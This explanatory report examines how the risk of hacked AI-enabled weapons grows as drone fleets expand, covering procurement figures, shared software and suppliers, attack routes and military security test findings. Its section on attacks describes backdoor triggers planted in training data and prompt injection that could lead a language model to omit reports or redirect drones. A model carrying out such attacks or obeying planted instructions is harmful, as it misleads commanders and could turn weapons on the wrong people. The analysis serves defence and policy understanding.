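# How the risk of hacked AI weapons changes as more of them are fielded

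## What does it mean to say the risk grows with the number of weapons?

An AI-enabled weapon is one that uses machine learning or similar software to navigate, recognise targets, select them or coordinate with other weapons. Armed forces already have many kinds in service. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and submarines, along with platforms that help commanders choose targets in real time. An enemy can attack the software that all of them run on. Some researchers warn that the danger of hacking grows with the number of weapons, because armies buy them in large numbers and often load the same programs onto every copy.

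Weapons that can fire without a person pulling the trigger have existed for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, lists the Phalanx gun and the Aegis system on American warships, the Patriot air-defence system and the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars. Programmers wrote the rules for these weapons by hand, so an engineer could work out afterwards why a given input had led to a given shot. Newer weapons use models that learn from examples instead of following handwritten rules, and their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is hard to predict. An attacker can target these models as well as the ordinary weaknesses of computers.

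### One quadcopter and the ways into it

One example of an AI weapon is a small quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, that carries an explosive charge. Its main sensors are a camera and a satellite-navigation receiver. Flight software on a small onboard computer keeps it level and steers it along a route. A recognition model, trained on many labelled pictures, picks out vehicles in the camera image. A radio link carries video to the operator's tablet and commands back to the quadcopter. Between flights, the quadcopter connects to an update server, which sends out new versions of the software and the model.

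The attack surface is every point where an attacker could try to get in or feed in false input, and it includes every part of the quadcopter just listed. Some attacks need no access to the software. Jamming drowns the radio or satellite-navigation signal in noise. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver takes for a true one, so that the quadcopter computes a position a kilometre from where it is. An adversarial input is an object or signal made to cause a model to misclassify what it senses. Vignard's 2017 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, gives the example of a stop sign altered so that a driverless car's neural network reads it as a speed limit. A pattern painted on a truck might do the same to the quadcopter's model. Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone corrupts the pictures the model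 learns from so that it malfunctions later.

Other attacks rely on a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a weakness in software, hardware, a model or a procedure that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method of using a particular vulnerability. Long programs always contain errors, and some errors are vulnerabilities. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lowest of those rates it would have about 2,000 errors. Most of them would probably be useless to an attacker, but an attacker needs only one usable error.

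A zero-day is a vulnerability that the system's maker and owner do not yet know about, so nobody has a fix ready. Such flaws can last for years. Vignard notes that Heartbleed, a bug in many of the world's computer systems, went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years.

Compromise means that an attacker can read, disable, mislead or command a weapon through its software, data or links. This includes an enemy who can only watch the quadcopter's video as well as one who can fly it back at the people who launched it.

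Suppose the army owns 10,000 of these quadcopters. A fleet is all the weapons in service at one time that share a design or a critical component. The shared component can be far from the aircraft. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the military's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon should include the software that selects targets and directs force. By the same reasoning, ten drones of different designs that get their targets from one program are a single fleet to someone attacking that program.

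An independent compromise is one that makes no other weapon easier to take over, as when an enemy uses a soldier's dropped tablet to take over the one quadcopter paired with it. A shared flaw is a vulnerability present in many weapons because they have the same code, model, supplier, key or server, such as a weakness in the flight software on all 10,000 quadcopters in a fleet. A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects most of them.

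### Three kinds of human control

How much harm a compromised quadcopter can do depends partly on whether a person can stop it. Scharre distinguishes three arrangements. In semi-autonomous operation, with a human "in the loop", the quadcopter finds a vehicle, shows it on the tablet and attacks only if the operator approves. In supervised autonomous operation, with a human "on the loop", the quadcopter goes ahead by itself unless the operator calls it off. In fully autonomous operation, with the human "out of the loop", nobody can observe the quadcopter and intervene in time, usually because there is no working radio link.

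An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The Pentagon uses nearly the same definition, which includes weapons that an operator supervises, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains. Other governments and campaigners define the term differently. This disagreement is one reason more than a decade of international talks has produced no treaty, although 128 states agreed in November 2026 to start drafting an instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

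The same machine can also move between categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the US company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. If only a setting or a standing order makes such a drone wait for approval, an attacker who gains command of its software might be able to remove that requirement. This is an inference, and nobody has reported such an attack on the Altius.

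Scharre raises a similar worry about supervision from a distance. The supervised weapons in service when Scharre wrote were mostly defensive systems on ships, bases and vehicles, with people close enough to disable them by hand. A remote supervisor can act only through software, so a single hack could both cause wrong attacks and lock out the supervisor. Jamming is a cruder way to cut off the supervisor. A supervised quadcopter that loses its link either stops attacking or continues as a fully autonomous weapon.

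Having a person in the loop does not always help either. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile. The operator accepted the identification and authorised the shot, which killed the crew. ARI argues that operators supervising on the loop tend to end up approving whatever the machine proposes, because they trust it and have little time to think. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. That might be enough for an attentive operator watching one quadcopter, but it probably wouldn't help someone watching fifty.

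### Where the claim comes from

The claim that the danger grows with the number of weapons came out of work on accidents. Scharre defined an autonomous weapon's damage potential as the amount of damage it could do between when it starts to fail and when a person can correct it. This depends on the warhead, the target, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. For example, the American HARM, an anti-radar missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked. The Harpy, another anti-radar weapon, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty seeker, the Harpy would have far more opportunity to find a wrong target, even though each can hit only one.

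Scharre argues that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to be in every identical weapon, so a military should add up the harm that every copy in use could do if they all began to fail together. Scharre calls this total the aggregate damage potential. For the quadcopter, it is what 10,000 charges could destroy if every aircraft failed at once. The total measures how bad the event could be without estimating how likely it is. Scharre allows that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one under human control, but argues that a rare failure across a whole fleet could still be catastrophic.

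People offer some protection here because they differ from one another. Soldiers make mistakes, sometimes terrible ones, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them across a battlefield would make exactly the same one. They can also refuse orders, and most would treat a radio order to attack their own side as an enemy trick.

The contrast is somewhat overstated, because people can also share a flaw when they all pick up the same habit in training. Army investigators looking into the Patriot shootings criticised the whole community of operators for "trusting the system without question". Still, the operators regained control of the batteries once they saw that something was wrong, while the Patriot's own software could not detect that it had hit a friendly aircraft.

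A year later, Vignard put hacking at the centre of the argument. When too many systems have the same code, any vulnerability in it is "replicated in each and every weapon". Older weapons have this problem too, but Vignard expects a flaw in an autonomous weapon to go unnoticed for longer, since the operators are further away and interact with it less. Using different code from different suppliers would limit the spread of a flaw, but it would also make the weapons harder to use together. Testing the combinations takes time and money, and the weapons may react to one another in ways that nobody planned. Vignard therefore describes a balance between diversity and the common standards that armed forces need for their weapons to work together.

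Both authors wrote when autonomous weapons were still mostly hypothetical. In 2016 Scharre wrote that they "generally do not exist". By February 2025 Russia had deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly find, select and strike targets without an operator, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited by Just Security. People have also applied the claim to machines other than weapons. RAND, a US research institute, has raised the possibility that millions of robots are "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", though it adds that existing security practices could mitigate the risk if people apply them properly.

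### Three claims in one phrase

"Cumulative risk" can mean that, as the fleet grows, an attacker becomes more likely to compromise at least one weapon, or that the expected number of compromised weapons rises. It can also mean that an attacker is likely to compromise many weapons at once. People switch between these meanings, usually to the most alarming one, but evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

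The Patriot's record in 2003 shows that a large number of exposures can make at least one failure very likely without any mass failure. According to Scharre, the coalition deployed sixty batteries while its aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, which created millions of possible encounters between the batteries and friendly planes. With that many encounters, even a tiny error rate could be expected to produce a shooting. Patriots shot down two friendly planes, the Tornado and, nine days later, a US Navy fighter. These losses were tragic but did not change the course of the war. The comparison with hacking is loose, because the shootings were accidents, whereas an enemy chooses when and where to try. Still, independent hacks of single quadcopters would add up in much the same way, since more quadcopters would mean more attempts, one of which would eventually succeed.

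The expected number of compromised weapons can rise while the chance of any compromise stays the same. Suppose an attacker has a one in a hundred chance of breaking into the update server during a war, has no other way in, and would reach every quadcopter through the server. The expected number of compromised quadcopters is ten if 1,000 are fielded and a hundred if 10,000 are. In both cases, the chance that the attacker compromises at least one is still one in a hundred. The actual number would never be ten or a hundred, because the attacker would compromise either all of the quadcopters or none.

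A mass failure does not need a large fleet. In 2007, eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line (*A Stable Nuclear Future*, 2019). Scharre describes it as a total computer failure that testing had not caught. The aircraft failed together, without any enemy action, because they had the same software and met the same condition at the same time. A ninth F-22 would have made the loss larger but no more likely. If the army in the quadcopter example had bought another 10,000 drones with entirely separate software and servers, attackers would have had more targets and the expected number of compromises would have risen, but a flaw in the old design would have reached only half the force.

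A single compromise can take a whole fleet out of action without the attacker touching a second weapon. Vignard suggests that if an enemy turned one quadcopter against its own side, commanders might ground the entire class while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or an attack.

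## How many AI-enabled weapons are being fielded, and what do they have in common?

Grounding a whole class of drones hurts an army more when the class includes thousands of drones, as some now do. The United States has ordered tens of thousands of small attack drones since early 2026, and Ukraine and Russia build far more. But published totals rarely separate AI-guided drones from the rest, and they often mix drones that soldiers already have with those that companies have only promised to build.

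### American orders

The largest American purchase is the Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion Pentagon effort to buy small one-way attack drones, which fly into a target and explode. Companies enter competitions called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly the drones on mock missions, and the highest scorers get the largest orders. The first Gauntlet, in Georgia in February and March 2026, led to orders for about 30,000 drones. In the second, in Colorado, operators made 1,858 flights with 23 designs from 19 companies (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). In September the Pentagon announced the winners and a plan to buy about 60,000 drones from them. All 11 designs in the second Gauntlet's long-range test flew 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of the drones in the first Gauntlet flew 10 kilometres.

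The programme's target is more than 200,000 drones by 2027. The first two rounds account for about 90,000, so more than half would have to come from later ones. Companies had until 13 October to apply for the third round, according to NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*, and a fourth should follow about six months after it. The target used to be higher. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* put it at about 340,000, with the price falling from $5,000 a drone to $2,300. By June 2026, in the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, officials were aiming for more than 200,000 at about $3,000 each. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

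The number of suppliers may shrink as orders grow. The Department of War originally planned to go from 12 companies to five while raising the number of drones per round from 30,000 to 150,000, and DefenseScoop has seen documents in which as few as three companies share the final round. If three companies split 150,000 drones, each would build 50,000 on average. Orders were already somewhat concentrated in the second Gauntlet. Terrill (2026) reports in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* that nine companies took the ten winning places, and that two Californian start-ups got more than a third of the drones, with 14,000 for Neros and 8,000 for Perennial Autonomy. Neros won places in both halves of the competition with the same model, the Archer AI, so nearly a quarter of the 60,000 drones would share one design.

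These numbers are much larger than those of Replicator, the Pentagon's previous attempt to buy drones in bulk. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, promised to field thousands of cheap drones within two years, mainly to compete with China. *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) reports that by January 2025 many people working on Replicator outside the Pentagon thought it was too small. The first Gauntlet alone led to orders for 30,000 drones. But Hicks promised drones in the field, and the 30,000 are only orders, so the comparison is better evidence of a change in ambition than of a change in what soldiers have.

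In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems that year to Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. These should not all be counted as AI-enabled weapons. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) shows that more than 24,000 of them were defences against drones, a category that can include sensors as well as interceptors, some of which may well use AI. About 1,300 were one-way attack drones, and about 100 were uncrewed boats and submarines.

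A small fleet can still be dangerous. The US Air Force wants 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). These large drones fly alongside crewed fighters, and each could do far more damage than a quadcopter with a small explosive charge.

### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine and Russia now build "many millions" of first-person-view (FPV) drones a year, mostly from cheap Chinese parts, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Pilots steer these drones by watching the picture from the drone's camera. Roblin, a journalist for a trade magazine, gives the estimate in passing and cites no official source, so it is only a rough guide. Even two million a year would be more than twenty times the number the Pentagon has ordered or planned to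 order in its first two Drone Dominance Gauntlets.

China's military drone fleet is harder to estimate. Robertson notes that one Chinese company, DJI, controls 90% of the consumer drone market, and that Ukrainian soldiers bought its drones and adapted them for war. This is good evidence that China could build military drones in enormous numbers, but it doesn't establish how many its armed forces own. Opposing armies can also have the same Chinese parts in their drones, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one of these parts might have the same flaw in their own drones.

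### How many have AI guidance?

The Department of War describes all of the 200,000 or more drones it intends to field as "artificial intelligence-enabled". But S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the official invitation to the second round of the competition to supply them, lists automatic target recognition, control of several drones by one operator, and navigation without a radio link as features of interest, but "not mandatory requirements". Officials expected drones with such features to outperform those that a pilot must steer the whole way, so the competition favours AI but does not guarantee that every drone will have it.

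The two largest winners both advertise some autonomy. According to Neros, the Archer AI can fly itself to a target its operator has selected, which makes it an AI-enabled weapon but not an autonomous one. Perennial claims that its drones delivered "precise, autonomous engagement" in the tests, which could mean that either the drones or their operators chose the targets. If both companies are right, between 22,000 and all 60,000 of the drones will have some AI guidance.

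The range is much wider for Ukraine and Russia. Suppose they together build five million FPV drones a year. If 1% have AI guidance, that is 50,000 AI-enabled weapons, and if 20% do, a million. The share can also rise after the drones leave the factory, since an update can add a recognition model to any drone with a suitable camera and processor.

### From the factory to the radio link

Before an enemy could hack a drone that the military has ordered, the company has to build and deliver it, and the military has to accept it, store it and issue it to a unit. Soldiers then have to switch it on and, for some attacks, connect it to a network.

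Many of the drones ordered have not yet been delivered or inspected. On 25 August 2026, more than five months after the first Gauntlet, Roblin found that the programme's public tracker listed 22,320 drones as ordered, fewer than the 30,000 that officials cite. Companies had delivered 13,440 of these, and only three of the 11 companies had finished delivering. All the drones delivered by three of the suppliers were still waiting for inspection. Roblin thinks the most likely cause of the delays was a shortage of parts that comply with American rules against Chinese components.

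A delivered drone may not be ready to fly or explode. Under the second-round terms, companies must supply one set of ground-control equipment for every 20 drones. They must also supply warheads or training payloads, with the devices that arm them, for at least 60% of the drones, and three-quarters of those payloads are live. An order of 60,000 drones would therefore include 3,000 ground-control sets and at least 27,000 live warheads. If each set can control only one drone at a time, the sets could control at most 3,000 drones at once, or 5% of the total. That limit would rise if each operator could fly several drones, which the Pentagon is encouraging, and the military could also buy more equipment separately.

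The number of drones exposed at a given moment depends on the attack. An enemy cannot jam or take over the radio of a quadcopter that is switched off in storage. An attack through an update server reaches a drone only while the drone is connected, which may be for a few minutes before a mission. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using a radio, so an enemy would have to get in some other way, perhaps through the ground station. But a software flaw that was there when a drone was packed will still be there when a soldier unpacks it, so stored drones count among those that a shared flaw could affect.

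Drones that explode on their first mission leave this count quickly. The average number in stock equals the number arriving per month multiplied by the average number of months each one stays. An army that receives 5,000 quadcopters a month and uses each one two months after it arrives has about 10,000 at any time, even though it receives 60,000 a year. If each flight lasts half an hour, an average of only three or four are in the air at once, though the number would be much higher during a large attack. Soldiers also switch drones on for testing and updates. An army at peace uses up few drones, so its stock can grow to many times this size, with almost all of it in storage.

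This turnover protects individual drones more than it protects the fleet. A destroyed quadcopter's replacement usually has the same software, and so the same flaws, unless the manufacturer has fixed them. The ground-control sets also survive when the drones explode, so an attacker who gets into one might keep that access through many missions. Reusable weapons stay exposed for longer too, and the Pentagon is seeking 1,200 drones that drop bombs and return, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Launches New ‘Gauntlet’ Mission C Competition*.

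### Shared parts and software

Drones from different companies can have a lot of software in common. ArduPilot, PX4 and Betaflight are open-source flight programs, so anyone can read, use and change their code. Competing companies can start from the same program instead of writing their own. ArduPilot and PX4 both use MAVLink, a standard format for messages between a drone and its ground station. Two drones with different frames, cameras and brand names might therefore run much of the same code and accept the same commands.

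The hardware also comes from a limited number of suppliers. Companies such as Nvidia and Qualcomm sell small processors that can run a recognition model on board, and few drone makers could design their own. Roblin describes an almost industry-wide shortage of sensors, chips, motor controllers and navigation systems that American forces are allowed to use. Companies short of the same parts are probably waiting for some of the same suppliers. Excluding Chinese parts removes one source of risk, but it may also leave American drone makers with fewer suppliers to choose from.

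Operators also use the same apps. The Android Team Awareness Kit (ATAK) shows soldiers a shared map of the battlefield on a phone or tablet. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2* describes soldiers training with it in January 2026 as part of the Army's move to its new command software, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). The Pentagon has told companies that the third round of Drone Dominance may require drones to link to ATAK or similar systems. One app could then connect to drones from every winning company.

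Nine companies have contracts worth $93.6 million in total to build applications for the US Army's new command software (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). For the Air Force's large drones, two companies build the aircraft and six others are competing to supply the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). If the Air Force put one company's software in both aircraft types, the two would count as one fleet. Since the summer, one Pentagon office has overseen most other American drones, along with their AI and swarming software (Scanlon, 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). A single office can standardise on one program more easily than several services could, though it can also buy many different ones.

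The weapons also share the servers that distribute their software. In May 2026 the Army planned to send new software to Central Command's forces within 30 days, and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll described it as "a push to all of the equipment around the world", according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances historic, first 'Right to Integrate' hackathon* (2026). Weapons of different designs can likewise get their data or updates from the same cloud provider.

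### The open-interface rule

The Army is also connecting weapons that used to work separately. In Operation Jailbreak, an exercise that ran from May to late August 2026, it asked companies to open their products' application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another's data or functions. At the first event, more than 50 companies opened 74 weapons, sensors and other systems. Driscoll got the idea from Ukraine, which had required manufacturers to do the same so that its drones, sensors and weapons could work in one command system.

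The exercise was voluntary, but the Army has since made open interfaces a requirement. Army Directive 2026-21 took effect on 24 August 2026 and covers the regular Army, the National Guard and the Reserve. *Dan Driscoll Issues Army Directive on Modular System Interfaces* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it applies to new and old programmes of any size. Contracts must provide for documented interfaces that give access to a system's data and control functions and comply with military cybersecurity rules. The Army's acquisition chief had until 22 November to issue detailed guidance. The directive does not bind the other services, and it probably does not cover the Drone Dominance competitions, because the Office of the Secretary sponsors them and a Navy centre handles the contracts. Open interfaces were only a preference in the second round of those competitions.

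The directive gives attackers more points to try, and an intruder who steals valid login details could find the commands already documented. It does not by itself create a monoculture, because weapons with compatible interfaces can still run entirely different code. The Army planned to test and harden the 74 opened systems at laboratories in Alabama and Maryland before operational use. It also promised to get the first updates to troops within a month.

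## How can an AI-enabled weapon be compromised, and what have security tests found?

An open interface adds one more way into a weapon that already had several. The table lists the main ways into the quadcopter, of which the army owns 10,000. An attack from one transmitter can affect many weapons at once, but usually only while they are within range. Changing something that every copy shares can also affect many, and the change can last until somebody finds it.

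| Route | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | How many quadcopters one success affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link | A transmitter in range and, to give orders, a key or a flaw | A broken link, the video or command | Those in range when jamming; with a stolen key, all that use it |
| Satellite navigation | A transmitter in range | Quadcopters with a wrong position or none | Those in range that rely on the signal |
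| Operator's tablet | The tablet, a login or malicious software on it | The operator's view and commands | Those the tablet controls, or more through a shared app |
| Onboard software | An exploit and a way to deliver it | Up to full command | One per delivery, though the exploit works on every unrepaired copy |
| Factory or supplier | An insider, or access to a supplier's systems | A weakness in place before delivery | All with the altered part or code |
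| Update server | Control of the server and usually a signing key | The power to replace the software | All that install the update |
| Training data | A way to add or alter examples | A model that makes chosen mistakes | All with that model |
| Adversarial input | Knowledge of the model and an object in the camera's view | A misclassified target | Those that see the object |
| Theft of the model | A captured quadcopter, or many chances to query the model | A copy to practise on | None directly, but it helps against all with that model |
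| Planted text | A way to put text into a language model's input | False reports or unwanted actions | All that depend on the model's output |

### Radio and satellite signals

The quadcopter's radio has to accept outside signals, so anyone in range can transmit to it. Jamming it takes enough power but no knowledge of its software. An enemy can watch the video if the link is unencrypted. Giving orders is usually harder. The MAVLink message format is public, so anyone can write a correctly formatted command, and the protection has to come from a secret key that the quadcopter uses to check commands before obeying them. If the army loads the same key into all 10,000 quadcopters, an enemy who extracts it from a crashed one could command any of them within radio range. If each has its own key, the enemy learns only the crashed quadcopter's key.

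Attackers can also use a weapon's radio to get into the software behind it, because that software has to interpret every message that arrives, and a malformed message can trigger an error. Radio and radar receivers can give attackers a way in even when a weapon has no direct internet connection. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that several officials in charge of weapons programmes said their systems were safer than others because they typically had no such connection. The Pentagon's office for testing weapons in realistic conditions (DOT&E) reported that "relatively simple" cyberattacks by radio caused critical mission disruptions in fiscal 2023.

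A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very faint near the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with imitations timed to indicate a different position. Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate, but an enemy can still jam them.

The harm a spoofed quadcopter causes depends on what it does when it arrives. If it explodes at set coordinates, it will hit the wrong spot. If it searches for a vehicle, it might find one outside the area its commander chose. The spoofer doesn't break into the software, so the quadcopter can often recover once it flies out of the spoofer's range.

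### The operator's tablet and the flight software

Encrypting the radio link does not protect a quadcopter from someone who has taken over the tablet that controls it, because the tablet holds the key. An attacker might steal the tablet, use a stolen login or trick a soldier into installing malicious software. In one of the tests that GAO reviewed, testers took control of the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time and could manipulate the system. Another weapon gave its users different levels of access but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. Taking over one tablet gives access only to the quadcopters it can control, unless the attacker can repeat the attack on other copies of the app or move between tablets through a network.

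Attackers often enter through a part of the system that looks unimportant. In 2015 researchers remotely broke into a Jeep Cherokee through an internet-connected component. From there they reached the network that joins the car's control units, which let them shut off the engine and control the brakes. Combining several weaknesses in this way is called vulnerability chaining, and each weakness might look minor by itself. In the quadcopter, an attacker might exploit a flaw in the program that handles video as a first step towards reaching the program that steers. Keeping a weapon off the internet doesn't rule out such attacks, since an attacker can get in through an infected USB stick.

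A shared flaw leads to a mass compromise only if the attacker can also reach many weapons. An enemy might spend months studying one captured quadcopter and develop an exploit that works on all 10,000 of that model, but would still have to get it into each one, perhaps by radio or cable.

### Suppliers and updates

One way to compromise the quadcopters is to tamper with them before the army receives them. Someone at a chip maker could alter a component, or a contributor to an open-source flight program could add a weakness that looks like an honest mistake. The army might have trouble noticing, because every quadcopter would behave the same way and none would stand out. But the attacker has to act months or years ahead, without knowing where the army will use the weapons, and a routine update might accidentally remove the weakness.

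An attacker can reach the whole fleet faster through the update server. Manufacturers commonly protect updates with a digital signature. The manufacturer computes the signature from the contents of the update and a secret key, and each quadcopter checks it with a matching public key. If an attacker breaks into the server and changes the update, the check fails and the quadcopter refuses to install it. The attacker also needs the secret key, a flaw in the check, or a way to change the code before the manufacturer signs it. In the earlier example, where breaking into the server was enough to compromise every quadcopter, the army either had no signatures or had left the key on the server.

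The army also uses updates to repair flaws, and slow repairs give attackers more time to exploit them. Officials in one programme told GAO that they were supposed to apply security fixes within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a fix could take months. Careful testing matters because a bad update to an aircraft or missile could be catastrophic. Some deployed weapons can receive updates only when they return to particular places. Makers of commercial software usually announce their fixes, so attackers can learn of flaws that quadcopters in storage still have.

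### Attacks on the AI model

The quadcopter's recognition model has weaknesses that ordinary programs do not, and nobody can find them by reading the code.

Someone who can alter the training pictures could poison them with wrong labels. If this made the model worse at everything, the army would probably notice in testing. A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, is harder to catch. For example, an attacker could add pictures of trucks that carry a particular symbol, all labelled as empty road. The model might recognise ordinary trucks as well as before but miss any truck with the symbol, so tests on ordinary pictures would not reveal the problem. The attacker might not need access to the army's own pictures, because companies often start from a model that somebody else has trained. Every quadcopter with the finished model would have the weakness, though it would affect only those that came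 across the symbol.

Adversarial inputs fool a model without changing it. An attacker typically starts with a pattern, changes it slightly, checks how the model's answer changes, and repeats this many times until the model makes the desired mistake. This is easiest with a copy of the model. Without one, the attacker can design the pattern against a similar model, and it sometimes works on the real one too. Outdoors, the pattern also has to work at different distances and angles, in changing light, and when muddy.

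Stealing the model makes this work easier. An enemy could copy it from a quadcopter that landed without exploding, if the army had not protected the files. An enemy who can only submit pictures to the model and record its answers may be able to train an imitation. An army that sends thousands of disposable drones across a front line should expect some to land intact, so a larger fleet probably gives the enemy more chances to get the one good copy it needs.

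Language models can be attacked in a different way, because they receive both their instructions and the material they process as text and do not reliably keep the two apart. An attacker can plant instructions in the material, a technique called prompt injection. For example, if an army uses a language model to summarise battlefield reports, an enemy might use an intercepted message to tell the model to leave out a certain unit. If the model only writes summaries, the attack misinforms an officer, who may have other sources. If the model can also assign targets to drones, a planted instruction might redirect them. The quadcopter's recognition model only classifies pictures, so this attack would not work on it directly.

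### What autonomy changes

A quadcopter that needs no operator can fly with its radio off, so an enemy has no link to jam and cannot send it false commands in flight. If the quadcopter also navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images, spoofed satellite signals will not mislead it. These large advantages are one reason armies want such weapons.

Autonomy leaves open every route that an attacker can use before launch. The quadcopter still has parts from suppliers, software from an update server, a model trained on somebody's pictures and a mission loaded from a tablet. It also depends more on its camera and model, because nobody checks their output. An operator watching the video would probably recognize a truck even if a strange pattern on it fooled the model. Autonomy therefore protects best against attacks that affect the weapons near one transmitter, and much less against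 attacks on things the whole fleet shares. This is an inference from how the weapons work, not a test result.

Faults may also take longer to detect, as Vignard expected. Without a link, the army might learn that something went wrong only when the target survived or somebody reported an explosion in the wrong place. The explosion would have destroyed much of the evidence. Small drones also fail for ordinary reasons, such as weather and weak batteries, so commanders could lose many before suspecting sabotage.

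But people can miss an attack even when they are watching. In one test, the team rebooted a weapon system to imitate an attack. The operators told GAO's sources that they didn't suspect one because unexplained crashes were normal.

Turning off the radio also prevents the army from calling the quadcopter back. A designer could leave on a receiver that accepts only an "abort" command with a secret code. That would restore some human control, but an enemy who obtained the code could stop every quadcopter in range that accepted it.

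### What testers found in American weapons

The best-known public evidence on weapon security is GAO's 2018 review. GAO read cybersecurity test reports on selected weapon systems that the Pentagon had tested between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed the military's test organisations and officials from nine weapons programmes. It found that nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities that could stop the weapon from doing its job.

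The testers rarely needed advanced methods. In one case, two people got into a system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several teams found systems with default passwords that anyone could look up online. A test official pointed out to GAO, however, that a determined enemy could spend months or years on a system, so it makes no real difference whether guessing a password takes hours or days.

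Operators often failed to notice the test teams' intrusions. One team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected, and another escaped notice despite being deliberately "noisy". One weapon's intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. The military did not always fix the vulnerabilities that testers found. In one programme, contractors had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the new team used the same ones to take control again.

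Some programme officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because the testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. The test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that real attackers have more time and money than testers, and that the extra access helps testers imitate the more capable attackers. The officials' objection may be reasonable for a submarine, which an enemy rarely gets to examine, but it is weak for a cheap drone, which enemy soldiers can pick up if it crashes. That would give them physical access, and one weapon in the review kept out remote attackers but not people with such access.

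The review is limited as evidence about AI-enabled weapons. It covered very expensive programmes, mostly still in development, and GAO noted that developers may have fixed some flaws before the weapons entered service. GAO kept the names of the weapons secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many used AI. The results are also at least nine years old. They show that a wealthy military with a large testing organisation can build weapons with elementary security mistakes, but they are not enough to estimate the chance that an enemy could break into a particular drone today.

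The tests also provide more evidence about breaking into one system at a time than about attacks through suppliers and company networks, which might reach thousands of weapons. Counterfeit parts were outside the scope of the tests that GAO reviewed. One weapon relied on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system.

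### The follow-ups

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found some progress, including more cyber testing. But some contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them, and contractors are responsible only for what a contract contains. The report covered only five programmes: a radar, an anti-jamming system, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. According to Defense Daily, three of the five had no cybersecurity requirements in their contracts at first.

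In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged whether 12 systems could survive the threats they were likely to face (*FY 2025 Annual Report*, 2026). It rated six as survivable, two as partly survivable and four as not survivable. The main reason for the poor ratings was vulnerability to cyberattack. Over the previous nine years, it had rated 40 of 132 systems (30%) as survivable.

Twelve systems are too few to establish that the rise from 30% to 50% is a trend. If each system still had a 30% chance of passing, six or more of the 12 would pass about 12% of the time. The office also tests different weapons each year, and "survivable" covers physical and electronic attack as well as hacking.

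DOT&E also runs a programme that sends friendly hackers, called red teams, to attack military networks during exercises. It supported more than 70 assessments in fiscal 2025. The red teams were finding it harder to break in and keep their access, which suggests that defences have improved. But DOT&E also wants more resources for the teams, so part of the difficulty may be that they don't have enough. Nine of the assessments tested physical security, and the testers found weaknesses at several facilities that would have let an intruder attack the computers inside.

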